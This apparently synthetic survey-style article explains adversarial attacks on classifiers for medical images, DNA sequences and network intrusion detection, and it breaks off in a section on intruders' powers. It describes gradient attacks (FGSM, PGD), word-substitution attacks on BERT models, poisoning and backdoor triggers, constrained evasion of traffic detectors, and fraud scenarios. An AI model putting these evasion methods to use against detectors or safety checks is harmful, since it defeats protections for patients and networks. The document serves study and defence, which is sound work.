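# Adversarial attacks on classifiers in medical imaging, biology and network intrusion detection

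## How a small change to an input fools a classifier

A classifier is a model that takes in a list of numbers or symbols and returns one label from a fixed set. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier give the wrong label, even though the patient, molecule or network connection the input describes has not changed. Most research on these attacks concerns everyday photographs, and the usual example is a picture of a cat labelled as a dog. More specialised classifiers have the same weakness, including those that read diagnostic images, label DNA, proteins or cells, or detect intruders in network traffic.

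In medical imaging, a typical input is a fundus photograph, a picture of the back of the eye. The output is a grade of diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* that a detector for this disease was the first AI system of its kind that the US Food and Drug Administration approved for marketing. The model receives the photograph as a grid of many thousands of pixel values.

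A biological classifier may take a stretch of DNA, written in the letters A, C, G and T, and label it "promoter" (the region where a cell begins to read a gene) or "not promoter". Many of these classifiers are genomic foundation models, which are large networks that developers first train on large collections of DNA and then adapt to a single task. *GenoArmory* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on such models, uses 26 datasets with sequences 70 to 1,000 letters long.

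A network intrusion detector raises an alert when traffic looks like an attack. Many detectors that use machine learning work from flow records. Each record summarizes one exchange between two machines, with entries such as its duration, the number of packets and the length of the longest packet. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) describe how software computes these entries from the raw packets, rescales them and passes the resulting list to the model, which returns "benign" or "attack".

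### Adversarial examples, noise and poisoned data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a classifier errs, while its true label stays the same. Dong and colleagues write the definition for images as

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε.

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, f the classifier and δ the change. The function d measures how far the altered input is from the original, and ε is the perturbation budget, the most change the attacker may make. For images, d is usually the largest change to any one pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 means the attacker may change every pixel by up to a hundredth of the range. Luo and colleagues use the same definition for DNA, where x is a sequence of letters.

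The formula limits the size of the change to ε, on the unstated assumption that a small enough change cannot alter the true label. This assumption is reasonable for an invisible change to a photograph. It is much less obvious for a DNA sequence, where changing one letter can alter what the molecule does, or for a network packet, which has to remain valid.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image they tried, they found a nearly indistinguishable version that a neural network misclassified. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces the idea back to theoretical work from 1988 and demonstrations against spam filters in 2004, and credits Biggio and colleagues with an independent discovery in 2013.

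In 2013, people were surprised by how little these changes resemble random noise. The damage depends on the direction of the change, not just its size. Szegedy and colleagues showed this with small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, designed to fool one network with two hidden layers, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. In another comparison, a classifier still got 51% of the digits right under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them.

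A model can also make mistakes because the data has changed since it was trained, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a network's traffic drifts away from last year's. This differs from an adversarial attack because nobody chose the inputs for their effect on the model. The distinction can be less clear in network security, where attackers keep changing their techniques, which elShehaby and Matrawy count among the reasons to expect drift.

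An evasion attack alters the input to a model that is already trained and in use. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker adds or modifies some of the training data. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that stays dormant until a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, appears in an input. NIST notes that the usual backdoor attack therefore requires control over both the training data, to plant the trigger, and the later input, to include it.

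### One step or many: FGSM and PGD

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, which meant solving a slow optimisation problem for every image. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

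The adversarial example is x′. As before, x is the original input, y its correct label and ε the budget. θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. J is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability and which training lowers by adjusting θ. The attack keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise J. The gradient, ∇ₓ J, is a list with one entry per input value, showing how steeply the loss rises or falls as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, as +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero). So each pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can also compute this one with little computation.

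With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but the pixels in these images record little more than "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the digits easily. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, assigned to an ordinary colour photograph. This took a budget of 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

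FGSM reads the gradient once, at the original input, and trusts it for the whole distance. Where the loss bends along the way, the step can overshoot or head in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps and reads the gradient again after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the input after t steps, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. If a pixel starts at 0.500, with ε = 0.01 and α = 0.004, three upward steps would take it to 0.512, and the projection returns it to 0.510. FGSM is the special case of one step from the original input with α = ε.

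Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, credit Kurakin and colleagues with an iterated, clipped version of FGSM in 2016. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a reason to use PGD as a benchmark. They started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, though they conceded that rare, isolated points with higher loss might exist. They also framed defence as choosing the parameters θ that minimise the loss after an attacker has maximised it over the permitted changes. This is the basis of adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial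 examples so that it can resist them. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack.

### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple model, the linear classifier, to explain why changes too small to see can move the output so far. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and assigns a label according to whether the total is above or below a threshold. An attacker who knows the weights adds a small amount ε to every input value that has a positive weight and subtracts ε from every one that has a negative weight. Each change pushes the total in the same direction, so the total shifts by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of input values.

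Suppose a linear classifier takes a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a weight of size 0.01, and the attack budget allows each pixel to change by up to 0.01 of its range. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the score shifts by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0, which is enough to move an image from 0.6 above the threshold to below it. If the direction of each change were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.01. With the same weights and budget, the score of a flow record with 75 entries can shift by at most 0.01 × 0.01 × 75 = 0.0075.

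This comparison understates the flow classifier's vulnerability, because real models with few inputs have larger weights. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) made this correction to the original argument. Designers usually set a network's starting weights at a size of roughly 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. The possible shift then grows with √d instead of d. For 10,000 inputs, that gives weights of 0.01 and a shift of 1.0, as above. For 75 inputs, it gives weights of about 0.115 and a shift of about 0.087. The ratio between the two shifts falls from more than 100 to less than 12. The paper proved the √d relation for untrained networks of most common designs and found in experiments that it persists after training, though stronger regularisation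 (penalties that keep a model's response smooth) weakens it and can remove it.

The example shows the effect of dimension alone. It does not prove that flow classifiers are safe, because training may give a few features very large weights, and someone who controls one end of a connection may be able to change its duration by far more than a hundredth of the range.

The linear account of deep networks is also unsettled. Many such networks divide the possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an image and its FGSM version lie in the same region, and found that they do not. The path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This refutes the strict claim that the network is exactly linear between the two images. However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found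 that the gradient at the starting point predicts the damage well in practice. Both results can be true, because a function made of many linear pieces can still rise steadily in one direction.

### Words and letters

DNA is a sequence of discrete letters, so an attacker cannot add 0.01 to each position. Luo and colleagues borrowed two of their attacks from research on text. A word-substitution attack ranks the words in a text by how much the model's score for the correct label falls when each one is deleted or masked. It then replaces the most influential words, one at a time, with words that should mean nearly the same thing, until the model's label changes.

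The two methods differ mainly in where they get replacement words. TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), takes near-synonyms from a table of word similarities. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a second language model to propose words that fit the context. On film reviews, TextFooler cut a classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, and BERT-ATTACK cut it to 11.4% by changing 4.4%.

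Researchers disagree about whether such texts keep their meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) combined human ratings with a probabilistic analysis of four word-substitution attacks and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. Jin and colleagues had reported that human judges still classified the altered texts correctly. The two findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because a bad review can change its meaning and still be a bad review. But a high success rate is weak evidence that a classifier is easily fooled when the substitutions are this loose. This is a greater concern with DNA, because nobody can tell by reading an altered sequence whether it has kept its meaning.

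### What the attacker knows and wants

FGSM and PGD use the model's gradient, and computing it requires access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. NIST treats this mainly as a worst-case test, since few real attackers know so much. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the model's internals. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, for example when the attacker knows a network's design but not its parameters.

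An attacker who lacks full knowledge of a model can use a query-based attack, which involves submitting inputs and studying the outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient numerically by moving an input value slightly up and down and observing how the score changes. If the model returns only the final label, the attacker can still search along the boundary where the label changes. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Rosenberg and colleagues classify attacks that use confidence scores as grey-box, while NIST classifies them as black-box.

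The other way is to use a surrogate model, which the attacker builds or obtains and can inspect freely. The attacker crafts adversarial examples on the surrogate and relies on their transferability, the degree to which an attack made for one model works on another. Szegedy and colleagues observed this in 2013, when digits altered to defeat one of their models produced error rates between 2% and 87.1% on the others, depending on the pair, though some of those models also made many errors on clean digits. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used transferability to attack models hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries to train a surrogate, the attacks succeeded 96.19% of the time against the Amazon model and 88.94% against the Google model. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regression, a simple linear method,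 both served as surrogates for every type of model in the study except decision trees. Real attackers' ability to send queries varies greatly between hospitals, laboratories and company networks.

Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated targeted attacks by altering a varied set of photographs so that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled them all "ostrich". The distinction matters for a classifier that grades retinopathy, because labelling a severe case as healthy is a worse error than being off by one grade. For an intrusion detector with only two labels, "benign" and "attack", the two kinds of attack are the same, because each input has only one wrong label.

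The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, roughly the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies, but papers compute it differently. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 inputs correctly before an attack and 40 afterwards. Luo and colleagues define the rate as the relative drop in accuracy, which is 50%. Li and colleagues subtract the remaining accuracy from 100%, which gives 60% and includes the 20 inputs that the model already had wrong. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues define adversarial vulnerability as the probability that a label-changing perturbation exists within the budget, whether or not a given method finds it. The plain drop in accuracy, here 40 of the 100 inputs, cannot exceed the vulnerability of those same inputs, but the rates of 50% and 60% can.

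## What the attacker must leave unchanged in an image, a sequence or a traffic flow

The attacker must preserve the input's true label, and what that requires depends on the field. An altered chest X-ray must still show the same disease, and usually it must also look unaltered to a radiologist. An altered DNA sequence must still have the same function in the cell. Altered attack traffic must still arrive as valid packets and do the same damage. The budget ε does not directly measure whether an input meets these requirements.

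### Feature space and problem space

A classifier receives a list of numbers, which is a point in feature space. The real object that the numbers describe, such as a scan, a molecule or a stream of packets, belongs to problem space. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi and colleagues (2020) give a general account of evasion attacks based on the gap between the two spaces. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) published an extended version. They write z for the object and φ for the feature mapping that turns it into numbers, so that x = φ(z). FGSM and PGD start from x and return x + δ. To fool a working system, an attacker needs a real object z′ for which φ(z′) = x + δ, and such an object may not exist.

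Someone who can edit a digital image file can set each pixel independently, so almost any x + δ is a real image if its values are whole numbers between 0 and 255. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) contrasts images with tables of data. Clipping values to the permitted range is enough for an image, but a table mixes continuous, whole-number and categorical entries, each with its own range and with relations between them. A network flow record is a row in such a table, and many conceivable rows do not correspond to any packets.

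A DNA classifier takes the letters themselves as input, so nearly any altered string describes a molecule that could exist. It is hard to tell, though, whether the new molecule does what the original did.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a problem-space attack, which alters the real object, can exist only if some permitted change to the object's features fools the model. They also proved the converse for attackers who know how to produce any permitted feature change by altering the object. Someone editing an image file roughly meets this condition, but someone sending network traffic generally does not, so a high success rate on flow records doesn't show that any attack would work on the network.

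### Four constraints on a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues list four things a researcher should specify about any problem-space attack. The available transformations are the changes the attacker can make to the object. Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does, or still means, what the original did. Plausibility means that it would pass as genuine to a person inspecting it. Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives any automatic cleaning before the input reaches the classifier, such as image compression or the removal of unused code from a program.

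Their own test case was Android malware, and the target was DREBIN, a linear classifier that records which components an app contains, such as permissions and web addresses. The attack only added code, taken from benign apps. It placed this code behind conditions that are never true, so the app should run as before. It also made it hard for code-analysis tools to recognise that the conditions are never true, so that a cleaning step would not remove the added code. The researchers then installed and started the altered apps on a simulated phone. Every app that their tool managed to build evaded the classifier, though this result excludes apps on which the code-transplanting software crashed. They describe the installation check as a smoke test, since it cannot explore everything an app does.

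The constraints carry over to scans, sequences and traffic, but they are not equally hard to meet in each.

### What a pixel budget stands in for

Pierazzi and colleagues summarize a well-known attack on photographs in which a single limit on the size of the change is meant both to preserve what the picture shows and to keep the change invisible. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, defend such limits for images, arguing that the size of a pixel change directly affects whether people can see it. This is a reasonable shortcut for photographs of cats or dogs, but a rougher one for the images a radiologist reads, because diagnosis can depend on faint details.

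The budget limits how much each pixel may change but not how the changes are arranged. With a budget of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, random changes across a lung would look like slight grain, while brightening a small disc by 0.02 would form a faint spot. If a real lesion differs from the tissue around it by only 0.02, the attacker could erase it within the budget. The patient would still be ill, but no radiologist could find the lesion in that image, so it would be odd to count the classifier's "healthy" as a weakness peculiar to neural networks. The budget is also too strict in some cases, since brightening the whole image by 0.05 would exceed it but rarely matter to a radiologist.

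Visibility also depends on how the hospital displays the image. A CT scan typically stores each point as one of about 4,096 levels, and viewing software displays part of that range, often about 400 levels for soft tissue, from black to white. A change of 0.01 of the stored range is 41 levels, or about a tenth of the displayed range. If the classifier receives the displayed image instead, a change of 0.01 is only 4 levels. The same ε can therefore be invisible or obvious, depending on which range it refers to. Bortsova and colleagues measured the visibility of their perturbations instead of relying on ε alone.

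### Three packets and their side effects

Suppose a flow consists of three packets of 60, 60 and 1,400 bytes, for a total of 1,520 bytes and a mean of 506.7. Suppose also that the detector associates large packets with attacks, so a gradient attack sets a lower target mean of 328 bytes. The table compares two ways of reaching that mean.

| Feature | Original flow | Mean lowered alone | Two 60-byte packets added |
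|---|---|---|---|
| Number of packets | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Total bytes | 1,520 | 1,520 | 1,640 |
| Mean packet size | 506.7 | 328 | 328 |
| Longest packet | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Standard deviation of packet size | 632 | 632 | 536 |

No traffic could produce the values in the middle column, because three packets with a mean of 328 bytes total 984 bytes, not the 1,520 recorded. A classifier will still label the record, since it doesn't check whether the values are consistent.

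Sending two more 60-byte packets gives a mean of exactly 328 and a record that real traffic can produce. It also raises the packet count by two, adds 120 bytes to the total and lowers the standard deviation. The flow's duration and the gaps between packets may change too. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features and write the result as x + δ + η, where η is the list of side effects. The attacker does not choose η to fool the model, so it may help or hurt the attack.

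Turning an edited feature into real traffic can undo the attack completely. For example, a detector's suspicion score might rise by 1 for every 100 bytes of mean packet size and by 1 for every packet. A flow of three packets averaging 507 bytes scores 5.07 + 3 = 8.07. Editing only the mean, to 328 bytes, lowers the score to 6.28. But the real traffic with that mean has five packets, so it scores 3.28 + 5 = 8.28, slightly more than the original. Pierazzi and colleagues show more generally that if an attacker has found the change that fools the model with the greatest confidence, turning it into a real object cannot raise that confidence.

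Even if the packets are valid, the program on the receiving machine must also tolerate the two extra ones, and the attack must work as it did before. Both conditions depend on the receiving program, and no column of the table records whether they hold.

### Algorithms that keep related features consistent

Some attack algorithms build such relations into the search. In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) first tested an attack that does not, an optimisation attack that Carlini and Wagner developed for images. They ran it on a classifier that labels internet domains as malicious or benign from records of the connections to them, and it succeeded 98% of the time. In one of the resulting records, a single machine had contacted the domain, so the average number of connections per machine should have equalled the total, but the attack had set the total to 233.56 and the average to 59.94.

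FENCE avoids this by grouping features that must change together into families. At each step it does the following:

1. It computes the gradient for every feature the attacker may change and picks the one with the largest gradient.
2. If that feature belongs to a family, it first changes the family's representative, for example the number of packets sent on a given port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic).
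3. It recalculates the rest of the family to match, such as bytes, durations, minimums and maximums. One rule caps packets at 1,500 bytes, which ties the number of bytes to the number of packets.
4. If the record has now moved too far from the original, it halves the change and tries again.

A feature without dependents gets an ordinary gradient step. The search ends when the label changes or the attempts run out.

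Chernikova and Oprea tested this on recorded traffic from a university network that included machines infected with the Neris botnet. The classifier used statistics for each port over one-minute windows. FENCE caused it to label 99% of malicious test records as benign at an L2 distance of 16. L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to all features, and the training records had an average size of 38 on the same measure. In their printed example, the attacker adds 12 connections to the infected machine's existing traffic. Because the attack only adds traffic, the original malicious activity can continue, so the case for preserved semantics is stronger than for most attacks on flow records.

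FENCE guarantees consistency only with the rules its designers wrote down. For simplicity, they assumed that the machine at the other end never replies. TCP, the protocol in their example, normally opens a connection with an exchange of packets in both directions, so a long TCP connection without a single reply is unusual. It isn't impossible, since the log they print includes a genuine record of one, but a firewall that tracks connections might drop such traffic.

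For the domain classifier, they had no raw traffic, only the features that a company had extracted from it. They could enforce the arithmetic relations between features but could not rebuild the traffic to check the result. The corrected version of their faulty example still contains 233.56 connections, although a real count must be a whole number. They also list the time since the domain's registration as changeable. No formula links it to the other features, so FENCE can change it freely, but an attacker can't make a domain older by adding connections and would have to wait or use a different domain.

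FENCE also needs an expert to write the families and update rules for each application. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) uses software to find many of the rules in the data. It distinguishes structure constraints, which concern one feature at a time, from relation constraints, which connect several. In its example of a phishing-page classifier, a yes-or-no feature with the value 0.5 breaks a structure constraint, and a page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites breaks a relation constraint. CaFA first runs a version of PGD that respects the type of each feature. Then a logic solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of rules, moves the result to a nearby point that obeys the relations found in the data.

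Rules found this way can include patterns that happen to hold in one dataset but aren't general rules, and can miss real ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured how many valid records their rules accepted and how many invalid ones they rejected. They also tried to turn altered feature lists back into web pages, which worked more often for CaFA's examples than for those of earlier methods.

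Other algorithms penalize broken rules. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses an attack called CAA, which runs a fast constrained version of PGD and then a slower search. The search looks for records that the model misclassifies, while keeping them close to the original and minimizing the penalty.

Such constraints leave the attacker fewer options, but at least part of the protection they seemed to give classifiers came from testing with a weaker attack. According to Ben-Tov and colleagues, Sheatsley and colleagues had found low success rates under automatically learned constraints and concluded that the constraints increase robustness. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran their own version of PGD with the same type of constraints, and it fooled the model while obeying them 87.6% of the time, compared with at most 60.0% in the earlier work. This result is about feature space,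 so it doesn't show how much the difficulty of producing real traffic protects a classifier.

In *NetDiffuser*, Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) warn that ignoring the constraints on network data may overstate how vulnerable detectors are. Their method searches for relatively independent features of a flow and changes only those. But an attacker may be unable to change one feature without changing another, even when the two are nearly independent statistically. They give the mean gap between packets in one direction as an example of a feature to adjust. That mean multiplied by the number of gaps must equal the time between the first and last of those packets, so changing the mean also changes either the number of gaps or the total time.

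An attack can also start with a change the attacker can make to the traffic, and then compute the features from the result. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) keeps the contents and order of an attacker's packets fixed and changes only when they are sent. Detectors often compute features over fixed time windows. If a window ends at 10 seconds, delaying a packet from 9.9 to 10.1 seconds moves it into the next window, and the counts and averages of both windows change together. The features remain consistent with one another because they come from an actual schedule of packets, but the attacker has less control over them. The method weakened detection for flows with enough packets to redistribute and had almost no effect on other kinds of attack traffic.

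Plausibility has received less attention than feasibility. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 papers that proposed new attacks on tabular data. Judging by titles and abstracts, 23 dealt with whether the altered records were feasible, and only one explicitly with whether they were plausible. Itzhakev and colleagues point out that spotting a manipulated row takes an expert, and that experts can't check every row by hand. They propose an automatic test that compares an altered record with genuine members of the class the model assigned it to. A disguised attack would then have to resemble benign traffic, not just any record in the dataset.

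### One letter of DNA

Cells read the protein-coding parts of DNA in groups of three letters, and most groups specify one amino acid, a building block of proteins. At one position in the gene for beta-globin, which is part of haemoglobin, the usual group is GAG, which specifies glutamic acid. Changing the A to a T gives GTG, which specifies valine. A person who inherits that version from both parents has sickle-cell disease. Changing the last G of GAG to an A instead gives GAA, which also specifies glutamic acid, so the protein stays the same.

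Both edits change one letter, so they are equal under any budget that counts letters. For a classifier that labels variants as harmful or harmless, the edit to GTG changes the true label. If the model's prediction changes from "harmless" to "harmful", the new prediction is correct, but a benchmark that kept the old label would record a successful attack.

Changing the codon GAG to GAA gives a far more exact synonym than any used in word-substitution attacks on film reviews, but it only guarantees the same protein sequence. A gene's letters can also affect how the cell cuts and joins the RNA copy, how long that copy lasts and how quickly the cell translates it, so a synonymous change sometimes alters how much protein the cell makes. The idea of a synonym mostly doesn't apply to a promoter classifier, because promoters work largely through short sites where proteins attach to the DNA. Changing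 one letter inside such a site may weaken it, while several changes elsewhere may have no effect.

After an edit, someone has to check that the original label still holds, which is much easier in some fields than in others. A radiologist can reread an altered scan in minutes. An engineer can replay altered traffic against a test machine and see whether the attack still works. For an altered promoter, a laboratory would have to make the sequence, attach it to a gene whose product is easy to measure, put both into cells and compare the output with that of the original. The result might hold for one type of cell but not for another. Databases of known variants help only with changes already studied, and relying on a second model's prediction means trusting another classifier.

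Confirming the labels in a benchmark as large as GenoArmory would require measuring whether each altered sequence kept its function. Without those measurements, a success rate for attacks on DNA classifiers combines sequences that kept their function and fooled the model with sequences that lost their function and that the model may have labelled correctly.

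## What attackers want, what they know and what they can touch

An attacker needs a reason to want a wrong label and a way to change the input before it reaches the classifier. A doctor billing an insurer, an intruder on a company network or a customer ordering DNA, for example, might have both. The table compares these attackers by what they could gain, what they can alter, what they know about the model and whether they see its output. The entries describe typical cases, and individual attackers may know more or less.

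| Attacker | Possible gain | What they can alter | Knowledge of the model | Do they learn its answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor or clinic billing an insurer | Payment for a procedure | The patient's image, before submission | Perhaps the general design | Yes, when the insurer pays or refuses |
| Company testing a drug | Approval of the drug | Trial scans, if it handles them | Possibly detailed | Usually, through the trial result |
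| Outsider in a hospital's image archive | Ransom or sabotage | Stored images, if the breach allows changes | Usually little | Rarely |
| Intruder on a company network | Continued access | Traffic to and from machines they control | A good guess at some features | Rarely |
| Customer ordering DNA | A sequence the supplier would refuse | Every letter of the order | Depends on the supplier's software | Partly, when the supplier fills or refuses the order |
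| Contributor to a public sequence database | Influence over future models | Their own entries | Often full, after release | Yes, if the model is public |
| Laboratory insider | A false or favourable result | Samples, files and reports | Often full | Yes |

### Billing fraud and altered pixels

Insurers in the United States pay for care according to codes that record each patient's diagnoses and treatments. Some doctors and hospitals "upcode", which means choosing the codes that pay the most, and insurers spend millions of dollars looking for codes they can refuse. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, argued that this conflict over payment gives people inside the healthcare system a motive to fool diagnostic classifiers. They cited an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011 and expected insurers to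 start requiring an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before paying. Anyone who could secretly change the algorithm's output could then affect whether the insurer pays.

Their dermatology example starts from the real case of a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. They then imagine that an insurer tries to stop such fraud by requiring a classifier to confirm from a photograph that surgery is necessary. In this scenario, the dermatologist adds invisible noise to the photographs, and the classifier approves every operation.

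A doctor has reason to alter an image's pixels only when the insurer, or a company working for it, runs the classifier on an image that the clinic supplies. If the insurer pays based on a code, the doctor can enter a false one. If the clinic runs the classifier and sends the insurer a written result, the doctor can falsify the result. Finlayson and colleagues assume that the insurer or its contractor runs the classifier, an arrangement they presented in 2018 as a likely future.

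Even then, the doctor could send a photograph of someone else's melanoma. Finlayson and colleagues argue that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could compare each image with the same patient's earlier ones and search its files for earlier images of the same body. An image altered with invisible noise would pass both checks because it keeps the identifying details. The checks are a good defence against large-scale substitution, since a fraudster would soon run out of fresh images. They are weaker against a single false claim, because neither catches a substitute if the insurer has no earlier image of either person.

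They also point out that specialists often disagree about borderline images. If a doctor altered only those, a human reviewer would see nothing odd. But the doctor also has the least need for an attack in these cases. The classifier may give a different answer for a second photograph taken from a slightly different angle, and the doctor can submit whichever picture helps the claim. Neither picture has been altered, so no one could later prove forgery.

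Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, suggest that this kind of fraud could be harder to detect than direct manipulation of diagnostic codes. That depends on whether the original image survives, because a doctor can explain a wrong code as a clerical error but would find it much harder to explain why a submitted photograph differs from the camera's own copy by a carefully computed pattern. Finlayson and colleagues describe a way to avoid leaving an unaltered original, in which an ophthalmologist fixes a patterned patch to the camera lens so that even the first copy contains the attack. Anyone who looked at the photographs would see the patch, so this method suits a process with no human reviewer.

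The second motive they describe is drug approval. They cite a median revenue of up to $1.67 billion for a cancer drug within four years of approval, and note that regulators increasingly accept measurements from scans as evidence that a drug works. If a machine-learning model measured the tumours, the company running the trial could alter the scans to make its drug look effective.

Altering scans to make a drug look effective would be difficult in a trial that compares two groups without telling the company who received the drug, because the company would need to know which scans came from treated patients. Suppose 40% of patients respond in each group, and the altered scans make the model count a fifth of the remaining patients as responders. Both groups now show a response rate of 52%, so the drug still looks useless. In a trial without a comparison group, regulators judge the response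 rate on its own, so the same increase from 40% to 52% could matter a great deal.

Insurers might cheat too. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a rule that obliges insurers to cover an eye operation whenever a classifier confirms diabetic retinopathy. An insurer could then alter mildly positive images so that the classifier labels them negative. It would need access to the images before they reached the classifier, and the patient's own doctor would still have the originals and could challenge the result.

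### Outsiders who must first break in

In all these examples the attacker already has a legitimate reason to handle the images. Bortsova and colleagues contrast such insiders with outsiders, who would usually need to breach a hospital's systems first. They cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images that anyone could view without hacking tools, on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. They also note that DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images, dates from before security was a concern.

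An outsider who can download the 45 million exposed images can't necessarily replace the copies that hospitals' classifiers will process, but the images could help them train a surrogate model. Finlayson and colleagues observe that most successful medical classifiers start from one of a few public networks, so an outsider may also be able to guess a classifier's design. Bortsova and colleagues consider attacks through a surrogate the most realistic kind for medical systems.

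An outsider who can change files in the archive could instead encrypt them all and demand a ransom, which requires no knowledge of the classifier. Fooling the classifier makes more sense for someone who wants to harm a particular patient or damage trust in a hospital without anyone noticing. Such a person might also add or remove signs of disease in the image, which could deceive the doctor as well as the software. In 2020, Bortsova and colleagues thought this less likely than adversarial noise because convincing medical forgeries were difficult to generate, but image generators have improved greatly since then.

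### Five powers over an intrusion detector

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) starts with an intruder who already controls at least one machine on a network and wants to stay undetected. It examines how much this intruder could know about or control five elements of the detector, and calls each of these a power.

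The first element is the training data. Reading it would let the intruder build a similar detector, and writing to it would allow poisoning. A company that trains its own detector normally keeps the data on a restricted machine. If a vendor trains the detector, the intruder would have to break into the vendor as well, which could expose every customer. Some detectors also learn from recent traffic, so the intruder may be able to influence later versions by planting traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues call this infeasible unless the intruder can see the training data, because otherwise the intruder can't tell whether the detector learned from the planted traffic. "Unreliable" may be a fairer word, because planting traffic takes little effort and an intruder could try it without confirming that it worked.

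The intruder can learn more about the feature set, the list of measurements the detector uses. Many detectors use similar measurements, so an expert can guess some of them but is unlikely to know them all.

Attackers are much less likely to know the detection model's parameters and decision rules, because the model runs on a well-protected machine that few other devices can contact. Apruzzese and colleagues add that an intruder who had taken control of the detector could reach any goal more directly than through adversarial examples. This is true of someone who can switch the detector off, but an intruder might copy the model without controlling the detector. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes an exercise of this kind in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Microsoft's own testers entered the company's network with a valid account, copied a model and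 its training data, prepared adversarial examples offline and used them successfully against the live service. This was an internal service on Microsoft's Azure platform, and the entry does not describe it as an intrusion detector.

The fourth power is access to the detector as an oracle, which means being able to submit inputs and observe the answers. Intruders rarely have this. They always control some of the traffic, because they have to send packets to explore the network, move data or give instructions to an infected machine. When malware reports to a server that the intruder runs, the intruder controls both ends of the connection. But the detector sends its alerts to the company's security staff, and the intruder can't tell from the traffic whether an alert went off.

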